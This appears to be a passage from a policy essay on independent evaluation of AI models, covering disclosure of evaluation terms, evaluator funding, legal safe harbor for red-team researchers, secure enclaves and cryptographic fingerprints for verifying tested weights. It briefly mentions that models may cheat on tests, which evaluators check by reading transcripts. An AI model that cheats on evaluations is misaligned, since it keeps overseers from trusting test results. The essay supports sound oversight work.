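Publishing the terms of each evaluation is the easiest improvement. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Through these answers, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra but that it got four, while the standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time available. Readers who know this will rightly put less weight on a reassuring result.

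In October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Disclosure alone doesn't strengthen evaluators' negotiating position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

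Independent funding helps with part of the problem, though even a well-funded evaluator needs the company's permission to see an unreleased model. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. Smaller organisations may not be able to do the same, but companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluator for each model. Donors can have opinions and investments too, so evaluators should disclose them.

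People who test models without a company's invitation need legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that companies' rules against misuse also discourage honest research. To test whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company may then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. The paper proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts for the research. It argues that company-run access programmes are an inadequate substitute for these promises, partly because the company picks the researchers.

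If a company worries that criminals would claim to be researchers, it could judge people by their conduct, such as whether they reported a flaw promptly and avoided other people's data, and let an independent person review suspended accounts. Such a promise would mostly help people testing released products. Invited evaluators would still be bound by their contracts, so those contracts need their own protection for reporting serious dangers.

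Secure computing could reduce how much the company and the evaluator need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read its contents. The company loads its encrypted model, the evaluator loads its encrypted questions, and the test runs inside. Only the result they agreed on comes out. The evaluator never gets the weights, and the company can't train its next model on the questions. The chip can also produce a signed record of which program it ran, so each side can check that the other didn't swap the test.

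This works best for tests that software can score. If staff need to read transcripts to see whether a model cheated, the transcripts have to leave the enclave, along with any secrets they contain. Large models also need many chips, which are harder to secure than one, and researchers have broken into enclaves.

A simpler tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file and that practically never matches a different file. A company could publish the fingerprint of the weights that evaluators tested, and an auditor could later check it against the model on sale. The company could do the same with its risk thresholds. For example, OpenAI could have published the fingerprint of a file containing its undisclosed thresholds for gpt-oss, plus some random text so that nobody could find the numbers by guessing. It could then have proved that the thresholds hadn't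 changed by releasing the file later. The fingerprint would not show whether the thresholds were any good, and OpenAI would still have to agree to release the file.
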